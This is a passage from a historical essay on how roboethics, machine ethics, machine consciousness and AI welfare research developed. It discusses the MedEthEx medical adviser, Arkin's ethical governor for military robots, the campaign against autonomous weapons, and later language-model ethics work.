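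Authors had also overlooked one another long before roboethics existed. Between 1981 and 1992, Sam Lehman-Wilzig, Marshal Willick, Robert Freitas and Lawrence Solum each wrote about the legal status of intelligent machines. Their articles appeared in a futures journal, an AI magazine, a magazine for law students and a law review, and none cited any of the others. Publication in such scattered venues could also have led to the later complaints. In the slides for *The Roboethics Roadmap*, Veruggio and Operto acknowledged the earlier debate, describing the robot-rights problems they left out of EURON's scope as "debated in literature".

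Organisers did not strictly enforce the exclusions at the fields' own meetings. At the 2005 AAAI symposium on machine ethics, Steve Torrance asked whether people should think about extending the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to future humanoid robots, and David Calverley spoke on legal rights for machines. According to Harris, neither seems to have argued that the subject belonged in machine ethics. They continued their existing research, and the organisers accepted it anyway. Both also contributed to a symposium on machine consciousness that year. Its contents list, published online by the British AI society (AISB, 2019), includes Calverley's paper on how to determine the legal status of a conscious machine. Later authors broadened the definitions further. In 2009, for example, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh used "roboethics" in a sense that included how people should treat robots.

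One exclusion may even have prompted research. In his 2000 essay, which left aside how people should treat machines, J. Storrs Hall noted that "we have never considered ourselves to have 'moral' duties to our machines". Gunkel quoted that sentence in 2006, in a first article on what he called the machine question, and has cited the essay in at least seven publications. Harris thinks the essay may have been a key influence on Gunkel, who in 2018 published *Robot Rights*, the first book entirely on the subject.

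These examples do not refute Harris's stronger suggestion that research on the moral treatment of machines might have sped up much earlier if some academics in machine ethics, roboethics and neighbouring fields had studied it more thoroughly. This is plausible, since a new field with funding and regular meetings can give a marginal subject an audience. But Harris offers no comparison that could test this counterfactual claim.

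### Counting names in 270 texts

Harris's keyword searches covered 270 of the 294 publications. The percentages for named authors leave out those authors' own publications.

| Search term | Texts containing it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi | 80 | 30.0% |
| Gunkel | 73 | 28.5% |
| Bostrom | 71 | 26.6% |
| "Machine ethics" | 70 | 25.9% |
| Bryson | 52 | 19.5% |
| "Roboethics" | 38 | 14.1% |
| Asaro | 30 | 11.2% |
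| "Star Trek" | 23 | 8.5% |
| Veruggio | 21 | 7.8% |

Veruggio's name appears in fewer than one in ten of these texts, so few of the writers can have taken their view of the subject directly from the roadmap. An indirect effect is harder to rule out. At least 17 texts contain the word "roboethics" without Veruggio's name, so the term had spread beyond the people who cited its inventor, and its limits may have spread too.

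Mention counts also don't measure agreement. Many of the 52 texts that name Joanna Bryson probably do so to dispute her claim that robots should be slaves. Floridi's high count is ambiguous too. He is known for arguing that every "information object", a category that would include a computer program, has some minimal moral worth. But authors interested in the moral treatment of machines have often cited a different article of his, written with Jeff Sanders, about whether artificial agents can act morally. In 2017 Floridi himself called speculation about robots' rights "distracting and irresponsible", given more pressing issues. Two years later he reportedly opposed the passage on artificial consciousness in the EU guidelines.

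The choice of texts also affects the comparison. Harris and Anthis searched for phrases such as "robot rights" and "moral patient", but not for "roboethics" or "machine consciousness". A roboethicist who discussed the treatment of robots in other terms could therefore be missing, which would make Veruggio's share too low. They did search for "mind crime", a phrase that Bostrom and his associates use for killing or harming conscious simulations. That and two other searches about suffering supplied at most 37 of the 294 publications, so they could have raised Bostrom's count but can't explain most of it.

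Even a genuine citation can make an author seem more important than they were. Bostrom was one of the transhumanists, futurists who wanted to use technology to overcome human limitations and expected machines to overtake human intelligence. In 1998 their association declared that it advocated the well-being of all sentience, including artificial minds. Harris found that other scholars often cited these writers, but mostly for what their predictions meant for human society. For several years the transhumanists had little direct influence on academic debate about AI rights.

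### A growing literature with few roboticists

Harris and Anthis searched four scientific databases and Google Scholar in August and September 2020. They screened the titles and abstracts of 2,692 results, many of them duplicates. They excluded newspaper articles, blog posts, and works that mentioned the subject only briefly or dealt only with whether machines could act morally. They kept 294 publications, the oldest from 1988.

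The cumulative total rises roughly exponentially. Harris places the start of this growth between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, and the curve keeps rising after 2006. A cumulative total can never fall, but a serious loss of interest would have flattened the curve.

The curve probably exaggerates the growth, because earlier authors used different words. The searches missed the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1964 article, which discussed the "civil rights of robots", and Lehman-Wilzig's from 1981. Academic publishing was also growing exponentially at the time, as Harris points out, so the subject may only have kept pace with it.

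Harris also reports that the number of AI conference paper titles with words related to ethics grew exponentially in the 2010s but not in the 2000s. Research on the moral treatment of machines may therefore have started growing rapidly before research on AI ethics in general. The comparison is rough, because the general ethics figures cover only conference titles, while the figures for moral treatment cover books and articles from many disciplines.

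Researchers also began citing older articles on robot rights more often soon after the roadmap appeared, so even if it discouraged people from thinking about the subject, it did not stop them from consulting earlier work. Other authors had cited Lehman-Wilzig's article only seven times before 2007, but 78 times by around the end of 2021, when Harris checked. Freitas's article also gained most of its citations from the second half of the 2000s onward.

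Roboticists are almost absent from this literature, however. Harris and Anthis sorted the publications by the lead author's discipline:

- philosophy or ethics, 28%
- law, 17%
- computer science or computer engineering, 10%
- communication or media, 10%
- psychology, 7%
- robotics, 1%

The last figure represents four publications. It fits the idea that roboethics turned roboticists away from the subject, but roboticists may write little about ethics of any kind, and Harris and Anthis did not measure that. The older attitude has lasted in places. IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona, divides the ethics of robots into three lines of research in its *Outreach initiative*. It puts robots' rights in a "more speculative" line, together with the possible emergence of general AI, and describes the technology involved as "still far from reality".

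Harris gives three explanations for the growth, none of which depends on the early agendas: robots and AI were becoming more common, a few early authors may have encouraged others to take up the subject, and news events attracted some attention. The influence of the early authors fits the timing reasonably well, because the growth began around the time several of them first wrote about the subject. The other two explanations fit less well. Harris also noticed that the subject had almost no journals, conferences or research centres of its own. Without them, researchers could publish but had difficulty finding one another, which would explain how a growing literature could still seem neglected.

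### Machine consciousness after 2006

The modern field of machine consciousness was about five years old when EURON's contributors called the subject premature. In May 2001, leading researchers met at the Banbury Center in New York State to discuss whether a machine could be conscious. Afterwards, the neuroscientist Christof Koch reported a consensus that "in principle, one day computers or robots could be conscious". Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, describes this workshop as the point when the field became clearly established.

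Another 2006 roadmap, by the biologist and Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, set out steps towards what he called a conscious artifact. A former colleague, writing in *Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact* (2021), still considered them the correct route but warned that each step was "a career in itself". The colleague left Edelman's institute in 2008 to concentrate on one step, the study of value systems. Edelman and others then began work on the artifact in earnest and made progress on mental imagery and on learning sequences. By 2021, as far as the colleague knew, nobody had combined all the steps in one system.

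A museum guide called Cicerobot, one of the projects that Gamez reviewed, shows what such research involved in practice. The robot worked in an archaeological museum in Sicily and carried a three-dimensional simulation of its surroundings:

1. When the robot moved, it sent a copy of its motor commands to the simulation.
2. The simulation predicted where the robot would be and what its camera would see.
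3. The robot compared the prediction with the actual image and corrected the simulation wherever they differed.
4. To plan a route, it tried out different movements in the simulation first, much as a person might imagine them.

Its builders, Antonio Chella and Irene Macaluso, linked the comparison in the third step with real experience. Others were more cautious. Alexei Samsonovich and Kenneth De Jong built a model of the conscious self but did not comment on whether it felt anything, and Luc Steels left that question open for his models of inner speech. So only part of the field's work bears directly on whether a machine could suffer.

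Researchers in the field did consider that question. In a 2007 review, Gamez discussed Metzinger's comparison of such experiments to breeding disabled infants for research. Gamez suggested that people might have to prevent machines from having real experiences, which would require systematic ways of judging how likely a machine was to have them. Gamez had developed an ordinal scale in 2005 that ranked machines by that likelihood. The review had a grant from one of the research councils that later hosted the British robotics retreat. Its ethics section cites Torrance and Calverley but not the EURON roadmap. Gamez submitted the review in January 2007, six months after the roadmap's restricted release, and may not have known of it.

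The two groups did overlap. Bryson, who would help draft the British principles two years later, wrote about machine consciousness in *Crude, Cheesy, Second-Rate Consciousness* (2008). She began by asking how people who can't say for certain what consciousness is could rule out having already built it. She then proposed a simple definition based on animals and used it to suggest which existing AI systems people might call conscious. So at least one person who described robots as products in 2010 had already studied the question and had not found it absurd.

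The field kept growing for three years after the roadmap. In 2007 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* received more and longer contributions to a special issue on machine consciousness than its editors had expected. They had to leave out a review of a new book on the subject, and Aleksander, Awret and Chrisley (2008) published the review with six co-authors the following year. In August 2008 Nokia hosted a two-day workshop at its research centre in Helsinki, and Conscious Robots' *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness 2008* (2008) preserves the programme.

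The *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* followed in June 2009. Chella, its editor, wanted to bring together work scattered across many unrelated journals. The description in Conscious Robots' *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* calls the topic "still highly controversial". According to Conscious Robots' *First Issue of the IJMC*, the contributors included Bernard Baars, who had proposed one of the main theories of consciousness, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth.

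The journal stopped publishing in 2014, as the philosophy news site Daily Nous noted when announcing its successor, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*. Elamrani calls the change a rebranding and dates it to about 2020, but about six years separated the two journals. This gap is the best evidence that the field stalled, but it is weak evidence that the roadmap was responsible, because researchers founded the journal three years after the roadmap and kept it going for five more. A small journal can also close for lack of money, editors or good submissions, even when research continues elsewhere.

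Elamrani's counts suggest that research continued. A Google Scholar search for "artificial consciousness" or "machine consciousness" returned 166 results for 1950 to 2009, 343 for 2010 to 2019, and 480 from 2020 until the paper appeared in March 2025. That is about 34 a year in the 2010s and more than 90 a year since. The totals are so low that the search probably covered only titles. The 2010s total also combines the years before and after the journal closed, so output could have dipped mid-decade without the total showing it.

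By the end of the decade, well-known researchers were publishing on the subject elsewhere. In 2017 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed an AI design based partly on Baars's theory. In 2019 Elamrani and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reviewed tests for machine consciousness and found that researchers' backgrounds influenced what they tested for, with engineers concentrating on the self and neuroscientists on the felt quality of experience. Progress in AI and neuroscience therefore contributed a good deal to the recovery, and Elamrani's history of the field does not mention roboethics.

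The *Aims & Scope* of the relaunched *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* covers ethics as well as machines that show "functional consciousness", the information processing that accompanies experience in people. The journal has some connection with the early robot ethics debates, since its board includes John Sullins, who argued in 2006 that robots could be moral agents. By March 2024 its contributors had moved from museum robots to language models, and the first article in that month's issue was "Is GPT-4 Conscious?"

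### How the subject returned

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a report that Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors published in August 2023, did the most to revive the subject. Language models had become fluent enough to produce claims that they had feelings, but these claims were weak evidence of consciousness because the models had learned from text by people who say the same. The report therefore examined how AI systems work instead.

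They first adopted the working assumption that performing the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, a view called computational functionalism. They then turned each of several scientific theories of consciousness into properties that an engineer could look for. According to Baars's global workspace theory, for example, the brain has many specialised processes that compete for a limited workspace, and a person becomes conscious of whatever information the workspace broadcasts to all of them. An AI system with separate modules, a bottleneck and a broadcast would have the properties the theory requires.

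The method yielded 14 indicators, and a system that has more of them is a stronger candidate for consciousness. The paper concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one. A guest post on Daily Nous defended the approach on the grounds that researchers can identify "fairly clear indicators" from the leading theories and check AI systems for them. The method partly provided what Gamez had asked for in 2007, and it drew on some of the same theories that machine consciousness researchers had tried to implement.

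Most of the 19 authors were neuroscientists, philosophers of mind or AI researchers, and none came from roboethics. Ryota Kanai, one of the neuroscientists, edits the relaunched journal, so the older field contributed directly to the revival. The two lead authors were philosophers at institutions concerned with long-run risk. Butlin was at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Long was at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The early agendas had set aside both long-run risk and machine consciousness, and separate institutes for the first were now supporting research on the second.

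*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, published by Long, Butlin and eight others in November 2024, argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious in the near future, or might pursue goals in a sophisticated enough way to matter morally even without consciousness. The second possibility is important because EURON's contributors had gone straight from doubts about consciousness to setting aside robots' rights. The paper asked AI companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern.

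Several of these authors had previously worked on animals. Jeff Sebo is an animal ethicist at New York University. Jonathan Birch, of the London School of Economics, led a review of the evidence that octopuses and crabs can feel, and the review influenced British animal welfare law. David Chalmers is a philosopher of consciousness. Others had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. This combination was new. Harris found the word "animals" in 80% of the 270 texts, but "effective altruism" in under 3%.

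Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hired Kyle Fish, one of the ten authors, in 2024 to work on the welfare of its models. The company announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it gave some models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and interviewing each one before retiring it. It described these as inexpensive precautions and said it was deeply uncertain whether its models had any moral status. Unlike the British principles of 2010, which protected users from becoming too attached to a product, Anthropic's measures were meant partly to protect the models themselves.

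### The field in 2026

By 2026 the main dispute was over the assumption behind the indicators. Seth, who wrote for the first issue of the machine consciousness journal in 2009, is now among the best-known critics of the idea that AI could be conscious. His article "Conscious AI and biological naturalism" appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 50 commentaries and a reply. Biological naturalists think that consciousness depends on properties of living things. If that is right, a computer could have all 14 indicators and still feel nothing. Seth and Butlin's group disagree about whether AI could be conscious, but both treat it as a legitimate scientific question.

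The subject had also spread well beyond universities. When the biologist Richard Dawkins joined the debate about whether a chatbot could be conscious, Seth replied in the press that it was "just all talk". Pope Leo XIV also wrote about AI consciousness in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, a newsletter on digital minds, he states that AI systems do not have experiences or feel joy or pain, and that they can simulate empathy without understanding what they produce. Veruggio had made a similar point about robots that display emotion.

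Scientists were still working on how to assess a machine for consciousness in 2026. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, published that September, sets out a framework for doing so. It cites both Gamez's review and the 2019 survey of tests by Elamrani and Yampolskiy.

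## What happened to the study of robots' own decisions?

Research on how machines should make moral decisions began before the EURON roadmap set the subject aside, and it continued afterwards with other sponsors. Computer scientists and philosophers in the United States built small systems that weighed moral duties against each other, and the US Army paid for work on a robot that would obey the laws of war. Much of the argument between these researchers and their critics was about the meaning of "autonomous", which people on all sides used in more than one sense.

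### Three meanings of autonomy

- *Operational autonomy* is the engineering sense, which EURON's contributors used. A robot vacuum cleaner has it because nobody needs to steer it.
- *Moral decision-making by machines* is the use of moral rules, duties or examples to choose an action. A machine can work alone for months without any such ability.
- *Human autonomy* is a person's capacity to choose their own goals and principles and to live by them.

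Veruggio knew that the word "autonomy" could mislead. In his interview five years after Sanremo, he and Operto discussed robots with autonomy "in the engineering meaning", and he listed "autonomy" among the terms that wrongly suggest robots have human mental properties. Yet he also asked engineers to consider how unreliable robots affect "human autonomy", and in the next paragraph he traced robots' unpredictability to their "operational autonomy".

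A single article on machine ethics could use "autonomous" in all three senses. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) wanted to prevent "increasingly autonomous machines" from causing harm, which is the engineering sense. They also discussed whether a patient's choice is "fully autonomous", which is the human sense. And they expected a later stage of research to produce "autonomous moral agents", machines that would make moral decisions and act on them.

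Campaigners against robot weapons also moved between the operational and moral senses of autonomy. In its first statement, the *Mission Statement* (2009), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) proposed to discuss prohibiting "armed autonomous unmanned systems", and added that machines should not be allowed to "make the decision to kill people". A weapon can select and attack a target without any moral reasoning, so operational autonomy is enough to make it dangerous. But the word "decision" suggests that the machine has taken over a moral judgment, which is what many people object to.

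In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, tried to separate the meanings of "autonomous". The group put the word in quotation marks even in the title of its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*. It defined autonomy as the capacity of human persons to make laws for themselves and called it "somewhat of a misnomer" to apply the term to artefacts, though it accepted that people widely used the term for the highest degree of automation. It left out the quotation marks when it wrote about "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", the established name.

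The group argued from this definition that no artefact is autonomous in the human sense, so none can have the moral standing of a human person, and nobody can shift moral responsibility onto one. This is a reasonable case against treating machines as persons, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could matter in the way an animal does, because animals don't make laws for themselves either. It also leaves engineers with the problem of how a driverless car should decide whether to brake or swerve. The group thought that debates about such cars focused too much on unavoidable accidents in which somebody must die, and neglected earlier questions such as which values should inform the design and who should weigh them. Machine ethics researchers had been working for more than a decade on how to weigh such values.

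### A field beside roboethics

Researchers were studying robots' own decisions before the subject was called machine ethics. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) asked how "free-ranging" mobile robots ought to behave and what their top-level instructions should look like. In 2004, the year of the Sanremo symposium, computer scientist Michael Anderson, philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented *Towards Machine Ethics* at an AAAI workshop in California. Michael Anderson later recalled that when they first had the idea, most people thought it belonged to science fiction.

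The AAAI symposium on machine ethics followed in autumn 2005, a few months before EURON's contributors met in Genoa. Anderson and Anderson reported that the participants wanted to clarify the nature of the new field and compare approaches. Machine ethics already had a name, a meeting and working programs before the roadmap came out.

Anderson and Anderson, who helped found the study of robots' own decisions, described it in *Machine Ethics*, a collection of papers they edited, as giving machines ethical principles of their own. They contrasted this with "developing ethics for human beings who use machines". Veruggio's group had made the same distinction but chosen the second subject.

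The Andersons also answered the idea that robots' moral decisions could wait until robots were conscious. In 2007 they argued that a machine would need something like intentions and free will to be held responsible for an action, but not to choose the right action and justify it by a principle. EURON's contributors had postponed artificial ethics partly "for the same reasons" as consciousness, but the Andersons' distinction separates the two questions.

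Other researchers tried very different methods. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die, labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and it gave plausible answers to new cases. He concluded that such a network would not be enough on its own, because people also need principles to revise their judgments. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues used formal logic so that a robot's software could prove that an action was permitted before the robot carried it out. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed searching the web for how people usually behave and letting household robots imitate the majority.

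In *Moral Machines* (2009), the first widely read book on the subject, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen sorted these methods into two kinds. In a top-down system, engineers write moral rules into the machine. These explicit rules can explain a decision, but they are hard to make precise enough for every situation. A bottom-up system learns from examples, so it adapts better, but its decisions are hard to explain. Wallach and Allen recommended combining the two. They also distinguished "operational morality", where designers foresee the situations and choose the right response, from "functional morality", where the machine detects what is morally relevant and selects among its options.

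Around that time, Allen said he wanted to avoid science fiction and concentrate on the next decade or so. The EURON contributors had used the same time frame, but he reached the opposite conclusion about what belonged in it. He thought machines were already making choices with moral consequences, such as approving credit card payments or allocating hospital resources, whether or not philosophers would call these real decisions.

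An interviewer asked Allen why so few people worked on giving machines moral sensitivity. Allen did not think the omission was deliberate. He said the field was new and it was difficult to bring together engineers, who preferred well-defined problems, and philosophers, who preferred controversial ones. His answer counts against the idea that roboethics had suppressed the subject, since he was well placed to notice any suppression and had some motive to complain about it.

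### A medical adviser that weighed duties

In July 2006, the same month EURON released its roadmap, the Andersons and Armen published a description of a system called MedEthEx. It advised on one kind of dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

An earlier program, Jeremy, had followed the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in adding up pleasure and displeasure. For each person affected, it multiplied a pleasure score from 2 to −2 by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and it recommended the action with the highest total. The arithmetic was easy to program, but the theory could justify killing one person to save several others. Anderson and colleagues therefore turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought we have several duties and that a stronger duty can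 override a weaker one. Ross had not explained how to tell which duty is stronger in a given case, so they built MedEthEx to try to learn this from examples.

The system worked in five steps and used three duties from medical ethics: to avoid harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy.

1. An ethicist scored both possible actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction.
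2. The ethicist stated which action was right.
3. The program subtracted one action's scores from the other's, which left three numbers for each case.
4. A learning program searched for the most general rule that gave the right answer in every training case.
5. For a new case, the system applied the rule to the new scores and reported which action was preferable.

Four training cases were enough. In the table, a positive number favours accepting the refusal and a negative number favours trying again.

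| The patient refuses | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| A drug that would ease a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumour | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add some months of life, in denial about having cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
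| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of depression | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

The health worker should accept the first patient's decision, even though the patient will probably die, because the decision is fully autonomous. The patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and passing fears. The other three decisions are not fully autonomous, so whether the health worker should accept them depends on what is at stake.

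The program learned from these examples that accepting a refusal is right if the autonomy score favours it by at least 3, or if the harm score counts against it by no more than 1 and the benefit score by no more than 3. Trying again is right if the harm score favours it by at least 1 or the benefit score by at least 3, as long as the autonomy score counts against it by no more than 2. This means that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or lose a large benefit.

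Suppose medication has left a patient confused, and she refuses a transfusion that would prevent severe harm but bring no other benefit. Trying again to persuade her scores 4 points better on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy, so the system recommends it. No training case had these numbers. The dilemma has only 18 possible versions, and the rule covers them all. It recommends accepting all nine fully autonomous refusals and two of the other nine.

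Anderson and colleagues thought the result supported Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. This support is weak, because ethicists supplied the training answers and the program could only recover a pattern already in them. A human also had to make the hardest judgment, whether the patient's choice was autonomous, before the system could begin.

Still, the example shows what roboethics had left out. EURON's contributors would have asked who is liable for bad advice and who may see the patient's data. They had listed the question of which kind of ethics an engineer should build into a robot, but did not try to answer it. MedEthEx answered it in part, by using the cases on which ethicists agree and passing the rest to a human.

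The Andersons and Armen began cautiously, with an adviser rather than a machine that acted on its own moral judgment. They did so partly because they expected the public to accept an adviser more easily, and partly because it preserved the idea that only humans are moral agents. They postponed the more contentious machine, much as EURON had, but did the groundwork for it in the meantime.

### Arkin's artificial conscience

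Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, came to study robots' decisions through roboethics. He attended the 2004 symposium in Sanremo and co-founded the IEEE's technical committee on the subject. He told an interviewer for Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation, that he was invited to the symposium at about the same time as he saw a video through military colleagues. It showed an American Apache helicopter attacking people suspected of planting bombs. No robot was involved, though one could have been. Arkin thought the first two killings were legitimate, but what happened next, apparently to a wounded man, seemed to him close to a violation of the Geneva Conventions.

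Arkin had received much of his funding from the Department of Defense since the start of his career, and he had no objection to that. In *On the Ethical Quandaries of a Practicing Roboticist*, he explained that technology he had helped to create was moving into warfare "with or without my participation", so he felt compelled to make it comply with international law. Under a contract with the US Army Research Office, he surveyed opinion on robots that kill and worked on how to give them an "artificial conscience". He had also read an army survey in which soldiers in Iraq tolerated or admitted illegal acts. He came to believe that robots could eventually behave more ethically than soldiers, a position he called highly controversial.

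His design places a component called the ethical governor between the robot's ordinary control software and its weapons. The governor checks any proposed attack against constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It permits lethal force only if the mission requires it and no constraint forbids it. After an attack, another component, the ethical adaptor, examines the outcome and tightens the constraints if the robot has broken a rule. Unlike the principle in MedEthEx, the laws are fixed in advance, and the robot doesn't reinterpret them.

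Arkin described the work modestly, calling his first steps "very preliminary" in the summary of his 117-page technical report, which the security specialist Schneier reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). He had narrow tasks in mind, such as clearing rooms and countering snipers. In the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, he ruled out giving machines human moral reasoning any time soon. He also opposed robot armies, even if they became possible, because people need to be present to understand "how horrible war can be". Shortly before his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* came out in 2009, Arkin wrote that he was no advocate of robot weapons and that public discussion might rightly lead to a ban.

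Arkin also had a historical reason for working with the military. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, had refused military money and criticised colleagues who took it. Arkin admired this stand but thought it had achieved little and set back the whole field, so he said he preferred to "put a rudder into the ship".

### The arms control committee

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, drew the opposite conclusion from the same military plans. In *Danger, danger*, published in Times Higher Education, he said he became aware of the threat in early 2007 and spent the next six months reading about it. Journalists had begun asking him about military robots while he held a public engagement fellowship from the EPSRC, the research council that later hosted the retreat on robot principles. After 30 years in AI he knew its limits, and what he read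 shocked him. He was happy for robots to clean, harvest crops and disarm bombs.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, came to one of the most practical problems in the field by what he called a roundabout route. He recalled that he had started by writing about robot pets and, as an exercise in applying some new arguments from moral psychology, about hypothetical artificial intelligences (Sparrow, 2010). Roboethicists found this kind of speculation distracting.

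In September 2009 Sharkey and Sparrow founded ICRAC with Peter Asaro, who had argued in 2006 for a wider robot ethics, and the physicist Jürgen Altmann. In *Armed military robots*, Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) explained that the founders had read one another's papers and found they shared concerns. Autonomous weapons had appeared in the plans of all the US armed forces since the early 2000s, and governments had not discussed the consequences with each other. The founders were worried about these military roadmaps and did not mention the EURON roadmap or any gap in roboethics.

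ICRAC agreed with Veruggio on the main point, that robots should not make the decision to kill. He wanted a chapter on robots added to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But roboethicists had written recommendations for scientists and engineers, whereas ICRAC wanted a treaty between states.

Sharkey respected Arkin's motives and gave several objections to the governor:

- No sensor could reliably tell a civilian from a combatant, and good rules are useless with bad information. Arkin expected a solution within 25 years, and the two men bet a pint of beer on it.
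- The law requires commanders to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, and no objective measure exists for a computer to use.
- War produces too many exceptions for anyone to program in advance. Soldiers have let insurgents pass unharmed because they were carrying a coffin.
- The promise of an ethical robot could weaken political opposition to robots that are nothing of the kind.

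The first three objections concern what is technically possible, so progress in AI could weaken them. The last is to the research itself and would apply even if the research went well. Arkin saw software limits on force as urgent work that almost nobody was doing. Sharkey would have preferred to spend the money on better ethical training for troops, though he conceded that if autonomous weapons were inevitable, work like Arkin's would be necessary.

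Some machine ethics researchers disagreed with Arkin. In September 2010 ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin, where 21 of the participants signed a statement calling it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force in war. Allen and Wallach signed it, a year after publishing their book on how to build moral machines. According to Altmann and colleagues, the two later argued that building a robot able to act ethically in war is harder than its advocates acknowledge, and proposed that the US president issue an order limiting when autonomous weapons may start an attack.

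The committee soon found larger allies. Human Rights Watch approached it in February 2012 and published a report calling for a ban that November. Three days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons that requires people to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, and by 2020 Asaro was one of its spokespeople, according to the Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). States held their first multilateral meeting on the subject in Geneva in May 2014, and Sharkey announced that the first part of the founders' aim had been met in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (2014). A case study for REF, the British assessment of university research, reports that Sharkey spoke to senior officers in 26 countries, four of which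 used his findings in officer training.

Arkin was still part of the debate in 2015, when he argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that "calling for a ban now is premature". He wanted to delay a ban so that research could continue, whereas EURON's contributors had used the word "premature" to postpone research.

### Military exclusions

The EURON roadmap had a chapter on military robots, and the British principles of 2010 allowed robots that kill in the interests of national security. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group still listed lethal autonomous weapons among its critical concerns. When European officials turned from guidance to law, they left out military uses. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI did not cover them, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.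 The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also leaves out national defence.

This exclusion has a legal basis that the earlier ones lacked, so nobody had to argue that robot weapons were improbable or distant. The EU's treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act's preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for lethal force. But the exclusion depends on how a system is used, not on its technology. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies had pointed out that the software in these weapons is not very different from that in civilian systems. The Act could therefore cover a program for recognising people when it is used in an airport but not when the same program is used on a military drone.

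The excluded work was already under way elsewhere. States continued to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose group of experts was due to report to a review conference in 2026. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4. Research on the machines' own decisions continued inside the military. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called ASIMOV to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether an autonomous system is ready for it. The drawback of this separation is that a civilian regulator who learns how such software fails has no authority over its military use, and a military laboratory may keep what it learns secret.

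### From moral machines to language models

By 2026 most work on machines' moral decisions concerned language models, and only a few of the people doing it called it machine ethics. Among them were Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) tested language models on more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and common-sense morality, and concluded that researchers could already make progress on "machine ethics".

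Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, is closer to MedEthEx. It is a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations to predict what Americans would think of new ones. Jiang's group based their framework on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, from whom the Andersons had also taken their method of moving between cases and principles. But the Andersons had used only four training cases, with answers from a few ethicists, while Delphi's judgments came from members of the public. *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a reply to the 2021 version of Delphi, objected that averaging people's judgments does not show what is right. The same objection applies to the web-searching robot that Rzepka and Araki had proposed.

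The methods that AI companies use to shape their models' values owe less to the older field. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers using a short list of written principles, and then trained it on the results. The paper cites recent machine learning work almost entirely, and neither the Andersons nor Wallach and Allen appear in its references. Yet Anthropic's longer constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, combines a few absolute prohibitions with a general preference for good judgment over rules. This resembles the mixture of top-down and bottom-up methods that Wallach and Allen recommended, although the resemblance alone is not evidence of influence.

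Roboethics may have contributed to this gap by keeping robots' decisions out of the better-known agenda, but the change in technology is a simpler explanation. MedEthEx needed a person to turn each case into three numbers, whereas a language model can read a description of the patient. Both the older work and the newer methods face the question of what a machine should do when ethicists disagree. By 2015 the Andersons held that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus. A hospital robot with one task could perhaps follow that rule, but people ask general chatbots about abortion, euthanasia and war, and designers have to decide how a chatbot responds, even if they decide it should refuse to answer.

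## Did scope statements decide where the money went?

Funders of research on AI and robots mostly wrote their own scope statements, and none of the main grant programmes appears to have taken its scope from the EURON roadmap. Applicants who ignore a funder's scope statement get no money. But a funder can also write one to describe what its staff already do, so it matters when each statement appeared and who wrote it.

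### The European call behind ETHICBOTS

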